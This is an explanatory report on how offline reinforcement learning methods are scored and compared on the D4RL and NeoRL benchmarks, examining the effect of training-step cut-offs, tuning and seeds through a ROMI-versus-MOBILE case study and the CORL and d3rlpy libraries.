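# Fair comparison of offline reinforcement learning algorithms on D4RL and NeoRL

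## Offline reinforcement learning and what a benchmark score measures

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset of past interactions, with no new interaction during training. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the state of, for example, a robot, a power grid or a patient. Ordinary, online reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, so it needs an environment where errors do little harm. Errors do more harm in hospitals, in factories and on roads, but all of these produce records, and researchers hope to use those records to learn better policies offline. They have proposed many methods for this, which they rank chiefly by scores on two public benchmarks, D4RL and NeoRL. A paper on a new method usually includes a table in which that method has the highest average score. How reliable such a table is depends on how each score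 was produced.

### Learning without trials

The dataset is a list of transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ that followed, and the next state $s'$. The behaviour policy is whatever chose those actions, such as a human operator, a hand-written controller, a half-trained agent, or several of these in turn. The goal is to learn a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Training usually uses a discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 (0.99 is common), so later rewards count less.

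Most methods get there through a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and obeying the policy afterwards. They fit $Q$ by moving it, one batch of transitions at a time, towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in $s'$. The reward and the next state come from the data, but $a'$ does not, and the dataset may contain nothing like it in any similar state. The network's estimate is then an extrapolation that may be too high or too low. These errors do not cancel, because the policy learns to choose the action with the highest estimate, which tends to be one with a positive error. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates carry independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. That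 surplus enters the target, then the targets of the states that lead to $s'$, and so on backwards. If every target overshoots by $\varepsilon$, the overestimate $e$ settles where $e = \varepsilon + \gamma e$, which gives $e = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

An online agent would try $a'$, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline agent never gets that correction. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) points out that strong algorithms built for online use can diverge even when trained on an expert's recorded trajectories, which show very few of the alternative actions.

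### The methods that recur in comparisons

Behavioural cloning avoids the problem by not learning a value function. It uses supervised learning to train the policy to reproduce the actions in the dataset, and it is the baseline that more complex algorithms should beat.

CQL (conservative Q-learning) keeps the value function but adds a penalty that lowers its estimates for actions outside the data and raises them for actions in the data. IQL (implicit Q-learning) never evaluates an unrecorded action. It estimates how good the better recorded actions are in each state, then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to the good ones. TD3+BC adds a cloning term to the policy objective of TD3, a standard online algorithm, which pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. ReBRAC starts from TD3+BC, also applies a similar penalty to the value targets, and adds several design changes such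 as deeper networks.

SAC-N and EDAC use ensembles of value networks (critics). SAC-N extends soft actor-critic, another online algorithm, by training N critics and using their lowest estimate. The critics' estimates vary more where data are sparse, so the lowest one is more conservative there. EDAC adds a training term that makes the critics more diverse, so it needs fewer of them.

The remaining five are model-based. They first learn a model that predicts the next state and reward, then train the policy partly on predicted transitions. This provides more training data, but the policy may exploit the model's errors. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. COMBO applies a CQL-style penalty to the state-action pairs that the model generates, without estimating uncertainty. RAMBO trains the model adversarially to lower the current policy's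 value while still fitting the data. Count-MORL bases the penalty on an estimate of how often similar state-action pairs occur in the dataset. MOBILE bases it on how much the value target $y$, rather than the next state, varies across an ensemble of models.

### D4RL

Before D4RL, research groups mostly tested on data logged from their own online training runs and followed no standard protocol. Fu and colleagues released a common set of tasks, each pairing a dataset, typically of about a million transitions, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. They describe the simulator as a compromise, because testing on a real system would require fresh data from that system, and techniques for estimating a policy's return from old data alone were not reliable enough. The simulator also gives anyone developing an offline method for D4RL an online environment they can use for tuning.

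The suite includes traffic control and simulated driving, but comparisons mostly draw on five domains.

| Domain | Task | Where the data come from | What a score of 100 stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Make a simulated Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d move forward | Policies at various stages of training | Return of a soft actor-critic agent |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a goal; reward only on arrival | A trained walker following a planner's waypoints | Estimated maximum |
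| Maze2D | Move a ball to a fixed goal | A hand-designed controller heading for random goals | Return of that controller |
| Adroit | Use a robot hand to hammer, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball | Human demonstrations, an imitator of them, or an expert policy | Return of a cloned policy after further online training |
| Kitchen | Bring several kitchen objects into a desired arrangement | Human demonstrations | Estimated maximum |

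A full task name such as hopper-medium-replay-v2 gives the robot, the quality of the data and the version. "Random" data come from an untrained policy. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained an agent online, stopped early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced while training to that level, including its poor early attempts. These sets are small, with about 200,000 transitions for Hopper and 100,000 for each of the other two robots in the original release. "Medium-expert" combines equal parts of expert and weaker data, totalling two million transitions.

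The other domains have their own labels. In antmaze-medium-play, "medium" is the size of the maze. Adroit's "human" sets contain 25 demonstrations per task, which is only a few thousand transitions each for the pen, door and ball tasks. Kitchen's "mixed" set contains no trajectory that completes the whole task, so a method has to combine parts of different trajectories.

For D4RL's AntMaze, Kitchen and Adroit datasets, *Value Memory Graph* (2022) reports that all versions contain the same transitions and that newer ones correct metadata such as wrong termination steps. These corrections can still matter, because a termination flag determines whether a target includes any future value. The v2 locomotion datasets changed more, and the Farama Foundation, which maintains D4RL, lists a fix to Hopper's performance among the changes.

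### NeoRL

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) objected in *NeoRL* that benchmark data of this kind are too plentiful and too exploratory. A company running a factory or a power network logs data from one cautious policy rather than a random one, often for only a short time.

To imitate such logs, they trained a soft actor-critic agent to convergence in each environment, took its best policy as the expert, and saved earlier policies that earned about 25, 50 and 75 percent of the expert's return as the low, medium and high levels. These percentages are approximate. On Hopper, the low policy earns 508 against the expert's 3,294, or about 15 percent. Each level has four policies. Three generate the training data, and the fourth generates a separate test set a tenth as large, intended for judging a trained policy offline before deployment. The preprint offers 99, 999 or 9,999 training trajectories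 for most tasks, while the version of *NeoRL* that Qin, Zhang and colleagues published in 2022 offers 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The 2022 version covers 52 tasks in seven domains: the same three locomotion robots as D4RL, plus industrial control, stock trading, building energy management and sales promotion.

Most of the data contain action noise. The collecting policy takes its mean action with 80 percent probability and samples one from its own distribution with 20 percent probability, to imitate human error. Hopper's high-level policies have a return of 2,294 without the noise and 1,551 with it. A method can therefore beat the average return in the dataset and still do worse than the noise-free policy a company would actually run. This distinction is central to NeoRL's own baseline experiments.

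### Where the two benchmarks stand in 2026

D4RL is still in use. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) normalises its results with D4RL's reference returns. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) sharply criticises how the field compares methods, but all nine datasets it recommends for testing come from D4RL. NeoRL is less widely used, and its results tend to appear in a second table after the D4RL results. It is uncertain what share of this year's papers relies on either benchmark.

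Newer benchmarks have joined D4RL and NeoRL. Polixir, the company behind NeoRL, has released a successor, NeoRL‑2. Its *Dataset Card for NeoRL‑2* describes seven datasets with matching simulators, for tasks that include blood-glucose control. OGBench, from 2024, focuses on reaching specified goals. The Farama Foundation has also moved D4RL's datasets to a new repository, Minari, and asks users to switch to it. The foundation says the Minari datasets follow the same principles as the originals but are not all identical to them, so "D4RL" in a recent table could mean either the old files or the regenerated ones.

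### The normalised score

Raw returns do not compare across robots. An expert HalfCheetah earns about 12,000 and an expert Hopper about 3,200, so a plain average would mostly measure HalfCheetah. Fu and colleagues therefore rescale each return:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R$ is the policy's average return over its test episodes, without discounting. The two reference returns are constants that ship with the benchmark. For Hopper they are −20.27 and 3,234.3. When Fu and colleagues ran behavioural cloning on hopper-medium, the resulting policy earned 923.5 on average, so its score is

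$$100 \times \frac{923.5 + 20.27}{3234.3 + 20.27} = 100 \times \frac{943.77}{3254.57} \approx 29.0$$

One point of normalised score equals about 33 units of reward on Hopper, 46 on Walker2d and 124 on HalfCheetah. Scores can exceed 100. For example, behavioural cloning on hopper-medium-expert earned a reward of 3,621.2, which is a score of 111.9. In AntMaze, a successful episode earns 1 and a failed one 0, so the score is the percentage of episodes that succeed.

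In D4RL, all datasets for one locomotion robot share the same pair of reference returns. Maze2D is an exception because its reference returns differ between datasets, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021) notes. NeoRL uses the same formula with different reference returns. For Walker2d, its preprint lists 1 and 5,143, while D4RL uses 1.63 and 4,592.3, so a return of 4,592.3 scores 100 on D4RL and 89.3 on NeoRL. Scores from the two benchmarks must be converted back into returns before they can be compared, and even then the policies have learned from different data.

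### From dataset to printed number

robomimic is an open-source library for robot learning, and robomimic's *D4RL* page lists TD3+BC at 61.0 on hopper-medium, from an average return of 1,965. At least eight choices lie behind that figure.

The first difference is the dataset version. robomimic tested TD3+BC on hopper-medium-v2. On hopper-medium-v0, *d3rlpy* (2021), which describes the codebase of the same name, reports 95.9 for TD3+BC, and the original TD3+BC paper reports 99.5. The code also differs, but the data probably explains most of the roughly 35-point gap between the v2 and v0 scores.

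A score can also depend on the algorithm's implementation and on the simulator software. The four codebases that recur in this literature are CORL, d3rlpy, OfflineRL-Kit and Unifloral, the last of which Jackson and colleagues wrote. Implementations of the same algorithm can differ in details that are not in its paper. A few of robomimic's HalfCheetah scores differ from the published ones, and its developers suspect that their newer version of the simulator's Python interface is the cause. For model-based methods, Jackson and colleagues note that earlier implementations copy the rule for ending an episode directly from the target environment, which gives the learned model knowledge that it did not get from the dataset.

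The third choice is the settings, which include the learning rate, batch size, network depth, discount factor and penalty strength. A codebase supplies a default for each, and keeping the defaults is also a choice. Fu and colleagues mostly used the defaults for their baselines.

They also stopped after 500,000 training steps, where a training step is one gradient update on one batch. Later papers commonly train for a million steps, and some for three million. Compared with longer training, a short run lowers the score of a method that is still improving when training stops and raises the score of one that peaks early and then decays. robomimic's table doesn't give a step count, so readers have to look for it in the configuration files.

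A seed fixes a run's random numbers, and the spread across several seeds shows how much of a score is luck. For the v0 result above, *d3rlpy* gives a standard deviation of 12.1 points. An average over three seeds would then have a standard error of 7 points, so a ten-point gap between two methods with that spread could easily be chance. Ten seeds would bring the standard error below 4, but Fu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both used three. Qin and colleagues explain that one more seed would have taken over 7,000 hours of GPU time.

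Averaging over a limited number of test episodes also adds noise, most visibly in AntMaze. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured score has a standard error of 5 points over 100 episodes and 16 points over ten. robomimic ran 50 episodes per evaluation and the TD3+BC paper ran ten, while the published *NeoRL* experiments used 1,000.

Which policy gets tested matters just as much. The last score is the final policy's score, while the best score is the highest from any evaluation during training and has the same bias as the earlier example of ten noisy actions. If a policy's true level stays constant and each evaluation errs independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten evaluations will overstate that level by nearly 8 points on average, and the best of a hundred by more than 12. robomimic averages the final ten evaluations, which gives a smoothed last score.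 Qin and colleagues kept only the policy from the last epoch for nearly all their methods.

The eighth choice is how much to tune, which includes how many configurations the researchers tried and how many simulator episodes they used to choose among them. To keep tuning separate from evaluation, Fu and colleagues divided D4RL's tasks into those where tuning is allowed, such as HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and those reserved for the final measurement, such as Hopper. Qin and colleagues object that this assumes access to a similar environment for tuning, which a real user seldom has. Many papers follow neither view and, as Jackson and colleagues observe, report final performance after extensive tuning on the test environment itself.

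### What "fair" could mean

The simplest rule gives every method the same number of training steps. This is easy to state and check, but the amount of work in a step varies between methods. One step of SAC-N may update hundreds of critics, while one step of TD3+BC updates two, and a model-based method also trains its model before policy training begins. Methods also need different numbers of steps to level off, so the choice of cut-off can favour one of them.

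Comparing algorithms at equal computation accounts for how much computation each step takes. But if computation is measured by time, the comparison favors algorithms with efficient code. Jackson and colleagues report that their reimplementations train on average 131.5 times faster than OfflineRL-Kit and 74.8 times faster than CORL. Under a time limit, a mediocre algorithm in the fast code could beat a good one in the slow code. Counting arithmetic operations instead would remove that advantage, but would ignore how well an algorithm suits real hardware.

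Equal tuning can mean that each algorithm gets the same number of configurations or the same number of test episodes. The limit on test episodes arguably matters most to somebody who has to deploy a policy, because training can run overnight on a computer, while each trial on a real machine or patient carries a risk. It is also the hardest limit to verify from outside, since researchers may have spent months adjusting their own method before they started counting.

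Researchers can instead compare methods at their best, giving each as many training steps and as much tuning as it can use. Qin and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on an algorithm's performance, and concede that the procedure favours algorithms with more settings to search over.

These rules can disagree. Suppose one method scores 70 after a million training steps and stays there, while another scores 60 after a million and 80 after three million. The first method wins if both are trained for a million steps, but the second wins if each is judged by its best score. If each step of the second method also takes three times as much computation, its three million steps use as much as nine million steps of the first. The second method would still win at that amount of computation, 80 to 70.

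## One method at one million and three million training steps: ROMI and MOBILE

The comparison between ROMI and MOBILE shows how much the choice of cut-off can matter. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ROMI, a model-based method, and compared it with six others on D4RL's locomotion datasets, training every method for a million steps. One of the six was MOBILE, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had trained for three million steps in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Summed over twelve datasets, ROMI beats MOBILE by 95.8 points when both are trained for a million steps, but its million-step total is 6.0 points below the one published for MOBILE after three million.

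### The million-step comparison

ROMI is a modification of RAMBO. In RAMBO, a weight, $\lambda$, controls how strongly the model learns to lower the current policy's value. In the RAMBO paper, $\lambda$ is only 0.0003. When Qiao and colleagues raised it to 0.1, gradients exploded on seven of nine D4RL datasets. ROMI instead trains the model to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest value found within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state, so a larger $\xi$ makes the method more pessimistic.

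Qiao and colleagues built ROMI on the version of RAMBO in *OfflineRL-Kit* (Sun, 2023), a library by MOBILE's first author, and used the same library to run CQL, IQL, MOPO, RAMBO and MOBILE. They ran Count-MORL with its authors' released code. They report that *OfflineRL-Kit* trains for three million steps by default, and that they cut this to one million for every algorithm to match "the general training settings" and "ensure a fair comparison".

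*MoMA* (2024), which introduced another model-based method, also limited training to one million steps for that method and for MOPO, CQL and IQL. But it used early stopping, so the methods may not have trained for the same number of steps.

Qiao and colleagues ran five seeds per dataset. On NeoRL they used 1,000 training trajectories for each of nine locomotion datasets.

| Method, at one million steps | D4RL total (12 datasets) | NeoRL total (9 datasets) |
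|---|---|---|
| ROMI | 953.5 | 472.2 |
| Count-MORL | 927.5 | not run |
| MOBILE | 857.7 | 456.4 |
| RAMBO | 804.1 | 382.8 |
| MOPO | 769.6 | 258.1 |
| IQL | 710.2 | 461.2 |
| CQL | 709.1 | 466.3 |
| EDAC | not run | 434.1 |

ROMI's total over the nine NeoRL datasets is only 5.9 points higher than that of CQL, a model-free method from 2020. If the spreads printed beside ROMI's scores are standard deviations over five seeds, its NeoRL total has a standard error of about 4.6 points. CQL's total is also noisy, but Qiao and colleagues report no spreads for the baselines in either table. Seed noise is a less likely explanation for ROMI's first place on D4RL, where it leads Count-MORL by 26.0 points and has a standard error of about 4.8.

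### MOBILE's published and rerun scores

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reprints MOBILE's published D4RL score for each dataset. The table below shows these scores beside those from the million-step rerun. It also includes MOBILE's scores on nine of the datasets from the *OfflineRL-Kit* README, which lists them without a step count.

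| Dataset (v2) | MOBILE, published, 3M steps | MOBILE, codebase README | MOBILE, rerun, 1M steps | Rerun minus published | ROMI, 1M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 31.9 | – | 28.5 | −3.4 | 31.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 39.3 | – | 39.4 | +0.1 | 38.4 |
| walker2d-random | 17.9 | – | 23.6 | +5.7 | 22.4 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 103.6 | 77.6 | −29.0 | 105.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 76.2 |
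| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 88.3 | 90.7 | +3.0 | 93.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 105.1 | 85.7 | −18.2 | 102.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 71.7 | 71.9 | 67.7 | −4.0 | 70.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 90.5 | 75.0 | −14.9 | 85.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 112.5 | 95.6 | −17.0 | 110.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 100.9 | 96.1 | −12.1 | 104.5 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 114.5 | 103.2 | −12.0 | 113.3 |
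| Total | 959.5 | – | 857.7 | −101.8 | 953.5 |

ROMI beats MOBILE's rerun scores on ten of the twelve datasets but beats its published scores on only three. On the nine datasets that the README scores cover, the totals are nearly equal, at 863.1 for MOBILE and 861.0 for ROMI.

ROMI's deficit of 6.0 points is barely more than the standard error of its total, so it is no evidence that MOBILE is the better method. Qiao and colleagues also report two different scores on each of two datasets for what appears to be the same ROMI configuration. Their main results give 104.5 on halfcheetah-medium-expert and 110.5 on hopper-medium-expert, while a later test of one of ROMI's settings gives 108.5 and 111.5. Using the later scores would raise ROMI's total by 5.0 and nearly close the gap. ROMI after one million steps and MOBILE after three million therefore seem to score about the same. This favors ROMI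 when training steps are limited, but it doesn't show which method would score higher if both were trained for three million.

On NeoRL, ROMI's lead over MOBILE disappears if MOBILE's rerun score on one dataset, HalfCheetah-low, is replaced with its published score. The rerun produced 38.9, and the published score is 54.7. The replacement adds 15.8 points to MOBILE's total, bringing it to 472.2, the same as ROMI's.

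### How much of the loss comes from the steps

The number of steps was not the only change in the rerun. Different people ran the code, probably with different software versions and certainly with different random variation, and any of these differences can change a score. The pattern of losses gives some clues about the cause.

Hopper accounts for 67.6 of the 101.8 lost points. MOBILE's score on halfcheetah-medium did not change, and its scores on walker2d-random and walker2d-medium rose. A general fault in the rerun, such as an incompatible simulator, would probably have lowered scores more evenly. Hopper episodes also end when the robot falls, so an almost stable policy can lose much of its return. Scores on such a task depend heavily on which checkpoint researchers test.

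Ordinary seed noise is an unlikely cause. In the *OfflineRL-Kit* README, MOBILE's standard deviation is at most 3.2 points on any of the nine datasets, but the rerun scores 26.0 points below the README on hopper-medium. A few failed seeds could explain the gap, since five seeds average 77.6 if three reach 106.6 and two get stuck at about 34. But the average would be the same if all five were still improving and happened to be passing 77.6 at a million steps. More training would help in the second case but perhaps not in the first. The table omits the rerun's standard deviation, which would distinguish the two cases.

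The README also lists scores for four other methods that Qiao and colleagues reran in the same codebase. The totals over the nine shared datasets compare as follows.

| Method | Codebase README | Rerun, 1M steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 863.1 | 766.2 | −96.9 |
| CQL | 723.2 | 678.6 | −44.6 |
| MOPO | 736.4 | 705.1 | −31.3 |
| IQL | 713.0 | 684.1 | −28.9 |
| RAMBO | 744.7 | 750.7 | +6.0 |

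MOBILE lost far more than any other method, while RAMBO lost nothing. MOBILE's need for long training would explain this better than a flaw in the whole rerun would. But CQL, MOPO and IQL also lost 29 to 45 points each, and the README gives no step counts, so we can't tell whether shorter training caused those losses. If something else did, it may have lowered MOBILE's total by a similar amount, and the shorter training would then explain only 50 to 70 of the 96.9 points MOBILE lost. RAMBO's total is weak evidence either way because its runs vary so much, with standard deviations in the README of 38.0 on hopper-medium and 45.4 on walker2d-medium-expert.

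Learning curves, which plot the test score throughout training, could answer this question. Qiao and colleagues publish MOBILE's curves for all twelve datasets, but only up to one million steps. A reader can see which curves are still rising at that point, but not how the scores would have changed with more training.

The original logs allow a more direct test. *OfflineRL-Kit* records test scores during training, and its README links to detailed logs of the runs behind its table. Any log that extends past a million steps includes MOBILE's score at that point. If the original hopper-medium runs also scored near 78 then, shorter training explains the loss, but if they had already passed 100, something else went wrong in the rerun. Qiao and colleagues do not report this check. Shorter training probably explains much of the loss, because the loss varies so much across datasets, but the exact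 share cannot be calculated from the published totals.

### How a cut-off changes a ranking

The simplest way for training length to change a ranking is for two learning curves to cross. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) describes such a case on NeoRL, where it compares SAMBO with a rerun of MOBILE's official code. On Walker2d-medium and Walker2d-high, SAMBO converges slowly at first, then improves fast and finishes with a leading score. It would have ranked lower if training had stopped during the slow phase.

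Long training can also ruin a policy, because errors in the value function can build up long before the policy visibly gets worse. In the experiment with RAMBO's $\lambda$ at 0.1, the value estimates on halfcheetah-medium-expert dropped sharply during training and the run collapsed. A short budget benefits a method with this weakness because training ends before the collapse. Early stopping, as in *MoMA*, offers similar protection, but it needs a rule for when to stop, and a rule that uses test scores also needs the simulator.

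Learning-rate schedules cause a less obvious problem. Many training scripts lower the learning rate gradually, and a common rule is the cosine schedule:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the initial learning rate, $t$ the current step and $T$ the planned length of the run. If $T$ is three million, the learning rate after one million steps is still 75 percent of its initial value, because $\cos(\pi/3)$ is one half. If $T$ is one million, it has fallen to zero by then. A low final learning rate lets the policy settle, which tends to help, but the shorter schedule also reduces the total amount of learning. Over the first million steps, the learning rates add up to the equivalent of about 910,000 steps at the full rate under the long schedule and 500,000 under the short one.

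"MOBILE at one million steps" can mean either the score a third of the way through a three-million-step run or the score at the end of a run planned for one million steps. Qiao and colleagues write in a footnote that they "only report the results at 1M steps" for MOBILE, which sounds like the first, but they write in their appendix that they set the training steps of all algorithms to one million, which sounds like the second. The two scores could differ if the learning rate decays during training, though the distinction would not matter if the rate were constant.

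### Settings chosen for another run length

Other settings can also suit one run length better than another. A strong penalty on uncertain actions may slow a policy's early progress but help later by preventing collapse. Similarly, when Ni and colleagues tuned their own method, NEUBAY, the best learning rate for one part of its networks was 0.000001 or less on seven datasets. They suggest that slower learning helps by curbing overestimated values. A learning rate chosen for that reason will tend to look worse if the run ends early.

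ROMI did not have this problem. Qiao and colleagues chose its settings separately for each dataset. They tried eight combinations, from four values of $\xi$ between 0.01 and 10 and two lengths for the simulated trajectories, and kept the value of $\xi$ that performed best. On D4RL, for example, $\xi$ is 0.01 for all four Walker2d datasets and 1.0 for three of the four Hopper datasets. They also tried three values for the number of neighbouring states that ROMI samples, found little difference on six datasets, and fixed it at ten. Since they gave all algorithms a million steps, they presumably chose these settings for runs of that length.

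Qiao and colleagues report no comparable search for the baselines. They left Count-MORL out of the NeoRL table because neither its paper nor the NeoRL paper provides reference settings, which suggests that the other baselines ran with settings recommended in earlier papers. RAMBO is a partial exception, because they tried five values of its $\lambda$ on nine datasets. The three smallest values, which include zero and the original 0.0003, gave almost identical scores, and the larger two made performance collapse.

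The rerun trained MOBILE for one million steps with its recommended settings, which may have been tuned for three million. Ni and colleagues describe it as common practice to adjust the hyperparameters of model-based methods, including MOBILE, for each dataset, and to tune offline methods in general on the final policy's performance in the true environment. MOBILE's final policy was the one after three million steps, so if its settings were tuned this way, they are the ones that worked best at that length.

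A fair comparison at a million steps would have included a separate search for MOBILE at that length, with the same eight configurations per dataset that ROMI had. MOBILE's score might then have risen substantially or hardly at all. The present numbers mix the effect of a shorter run with the effect of settings that may not suit a shorter run.

### What equal steps leave unequal

One difference is batch size. ROMI uses batches of 256 transitions, half from the dataset and half from its model, so it draws 256 million transitions in a million steps and would draw 768 million in three million. A method with batches of 1,024 would draw 1.024 billion in a million steps. The larger batches roughly halve the random error in the gradient, but they are not equivalent to four times as many steps because the number of updates stays the same.

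The amount of work that counts as one step also differs between algorithms. EDAC updates more critics than CQL, and MOBILE computes value targets under several learned models. ROMI keeps training its model while the policy learns, and also trains a network that sets how much weight each recorded transition gets in the model's training.

ROMI trains its model for 50 epochs before the count of training steps begins. If an epoch is one pass through the data in batches of 256, this takes about 195,000 updates on a dataset of a million transitions, nearly a fifth as many as the million policy updates that follow. RAMBO stops training its model when the error on held-out data stops improving. ROMI is otherwise built on RAMBO's code, but Qiao and colleagues replaced this rule with a fixed 50 epochs because training under it could take too long. The two methods may therefore begin policy training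 with models of different quality, which could account for a little of the difference between them.

Methods can also differ in the information they are given. ROMI's model does not predict rewards, because Qiao and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, citing the MOBILE paper. Any baseline that has to estimate rewards from the data faces a harder problem, however many steps it trains for.

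Averaged over the twelve D4RL datasets, ROMI took 29.2 seconds per epoch of policy training, about 26 percent longer than RAMBO's 23.1. Qiao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the weighting network. In the time ROMI takes to train for one million steps, RAMBO could train for 1.26 million. The extra steps would probably not reverse their order, since RAMBO trails by 149.4 points. Qiao and colleagues give no running times for MOBILE or Count-MORL, the two baselines closest to ROMI on D4RL, so the methods in their table cannot be ranked at equal running time.

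### Twelve hours on the same GPU

In *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021) limited training by time instead of steps. They reimplemented a range of leading offline methods in one framework and gave each method 12 hours on the same type of GPU.

Under this rule, Blondé and colleagues found that no method did best on both data from a poor policy and data from an expert. They explain this by how strongly each method assumes that the recorded behaviour was already optimal. Most of the methods they tested made this assumption too strongly to cope with poor data.

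A single total can hide this kind of pattern. In the million-step comparison, for example, MOBILE beats ROMI on two of the three random datasets but loses on all nine higher-quality ones. Blondé and colleagues also gave their agents no information about data quality, whereas ROMI uses a separate value of $\xi$ for each dataset, which can indirectly adapt the method to the quality of the data.

Time limits usually favour methods with efficient code. Blondé and colleagues reduced this bias by writing all the methods in the same framework, although one method can still suit a GPU better than another. A time limit is also harder to reproduce than a step limit. A million steps means the same number of updates on any machine, but a GPU from 2021 completes fewer steps in twelve hours than a newer one, so anybody who wants to add a new method to the comparison needs the same hardware or has to rerun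 everything.

The 12-hour limit would also have allowed longer runs than those in Qiao and colleagues' comparison. If one of their epochs contains 1,000 steps, their hardware could have trained ROMI for about 1.5 million steps in 12 hours and RAMBO for about 1.9 million, not counting the initial training of the model.

### One budget for all, or one for each

One reason to use a common step count is that researchers usually want the method they introduce to win. If each method can have its own budget, they can keep training theirs until the score looks good. A common limit fixed in advance prevents this, and it also keeps a new method from winning merely because it trained longer. Few readers would have accepted a comparison in which ROMI trained for three million steps and MOBILE for one million.

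On the other hand, the length of a run is part of a method, much like its learning rate. MOBILE recommends three million steps, so a run of one million tests a version that the paper never proposed. Someone deploying a policy on a real machine would rarely stop training early to save a few hours of computation, because a better policy may run for years. For this user, the published 959.5 is more relevant than the rerun's 857.7, provided others can reproduce it.

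Giving each method the same step limit is the better default when the question is which algorithm learns more from a given amount of training, but each method's settings should also suit that limit. Qiao and colleagues met this condition for ROMI but, as far as their paper shows, not for MOBILE. Their result supports the claim that ROMI outscores MOBILE at a million steps under MOBILE's recommended settings, but does not establish that ROMI is better in general. To their credit, they disclose in a footnote to the table that the MOBILE paper used three million steps. They could easily have printed the published scores next to the rerun ones to show readers how much depends on the cut-off.

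Whole learning curves would be more informative. If every method runs to the longest budget that any of them needs, readers can compare them at one million steps, three million, or whatever number they can run themselves. A second axis in hours would also let them compare methods at equal training time. The curves should show each seed separately, because two failed runs and five slow ones can produce the same average. If the learning rate decays, the paper should also include separate runs with the decay scheduled for each shorter length. Authors should state which step will provide the headline score before training, so that they cannot pick each method's best point afterwards.

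Curves cannot correct for unequal tuning, and they take compute to produce. Extending ROMI's 60 D4RL runs from one million to three million steps would take about 970 GPU-hours at the speed Qiao and colleagues report, again assuming 1,000 steps per epoch. That is ten days on the four GPUs they list, though running several at once on each GPU could shorten this, since each run needs only about 3.3 gigabytes of memory. The baselines would need similar extensions, but part of that work may already be done where the original authors have published logs of their long runs, as MOBILE's first author has.

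## Ten baselines rerun in one library: the CORL benchmark

The library CORL (Clean Offline Reinforcement Learning) provides full training logs for a set of baselines, all rerun in the same codebase, so readers can choose their own cut-off. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues' *CORL* (2022) covered nine methods on 15 D4RL datasets. Their extended version, published at NeurIPS in 2023, covers ten methods on 30 datasets and adds methods that continue training online.

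Three of the ten baselines have not appeared earlier in this report. AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) clones the recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high estimated value, much as IQL does, but its value targets use the current policy's own actions. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return the user asks for, without learning a value function. "10% cloning" is behavioural cloning on the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns.

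### One file or many modules

CORL implements each algorithm in its own Python file, which contains the networks, training loop and evaluation. The TD3+BC file has 505 lines. The Decision Transformer file has 512, while the original Decision Transformer code is spread over more than ten files. Configuration files hold the settings for each dataset. Every run saves its source code, software versions, hardware details, settings and test scores to Weights & Biases, a commercial tracking service. In *CORL*, his announcement of the release, Kurenkov (2022) presented the logs as a way to avoid relying solely on the final scores in papers.

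The older library *d3rlpy* is modular. Its algorithms share components, and users can train any algorithm with the same few commands. For example, TD3 updates its policy only once every two steps, and the library implements this by changing how often it calls the update routine, not the routine itself. The developers argue that other researchers struggle to use authors' own implementations because these are scattered across repositories without a common interface. Shared code also allows one correction to reach every algorithm.

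Tarasov and colleagues reply that such abstractions hide details that affect performance. For example, CORL subtracts 1 from each AntMaze reward for most methods, but for CQL it converts rewards of 0 and 1 into −5 and 5. Someone reading a single file can find such a line quickly. However, this design duplicates code, so developers have to repeat a correction in every file that needs it.

Small details can greatly change a benchmark score, even within CORL. In 2022, 10% cloning ranked trajectories by their discounted return, with a discount factor of 0.99. In 2023 the factor was 1, which is the only difference between the two printed lists of settings, and the score on hopper-medium-replay rose from 23.9 to 70.4. The likely reason is that, if the reward per step is constant, the first 300 steps make up 95 percent of a discounted return over 1,000 steps, so a Hopper that falls after 300 steps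 ranks almost as high as one that stays up for the whole episode.

The two libraries also use different settings for AWAC. d3rlpy uses batches of 1,024 transitions and four hidden layers, while CORL uses batches of 256 and two hidden layers. The parameter that controls how strongly AWAC favours better actions differs too. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, AWAC scores 16.1 in d3rlpy and 95.0 in CORL. The settings are only one possible cause, because d3rlpy's benchmark used the older v0 data and stopped after 500,000 steps.

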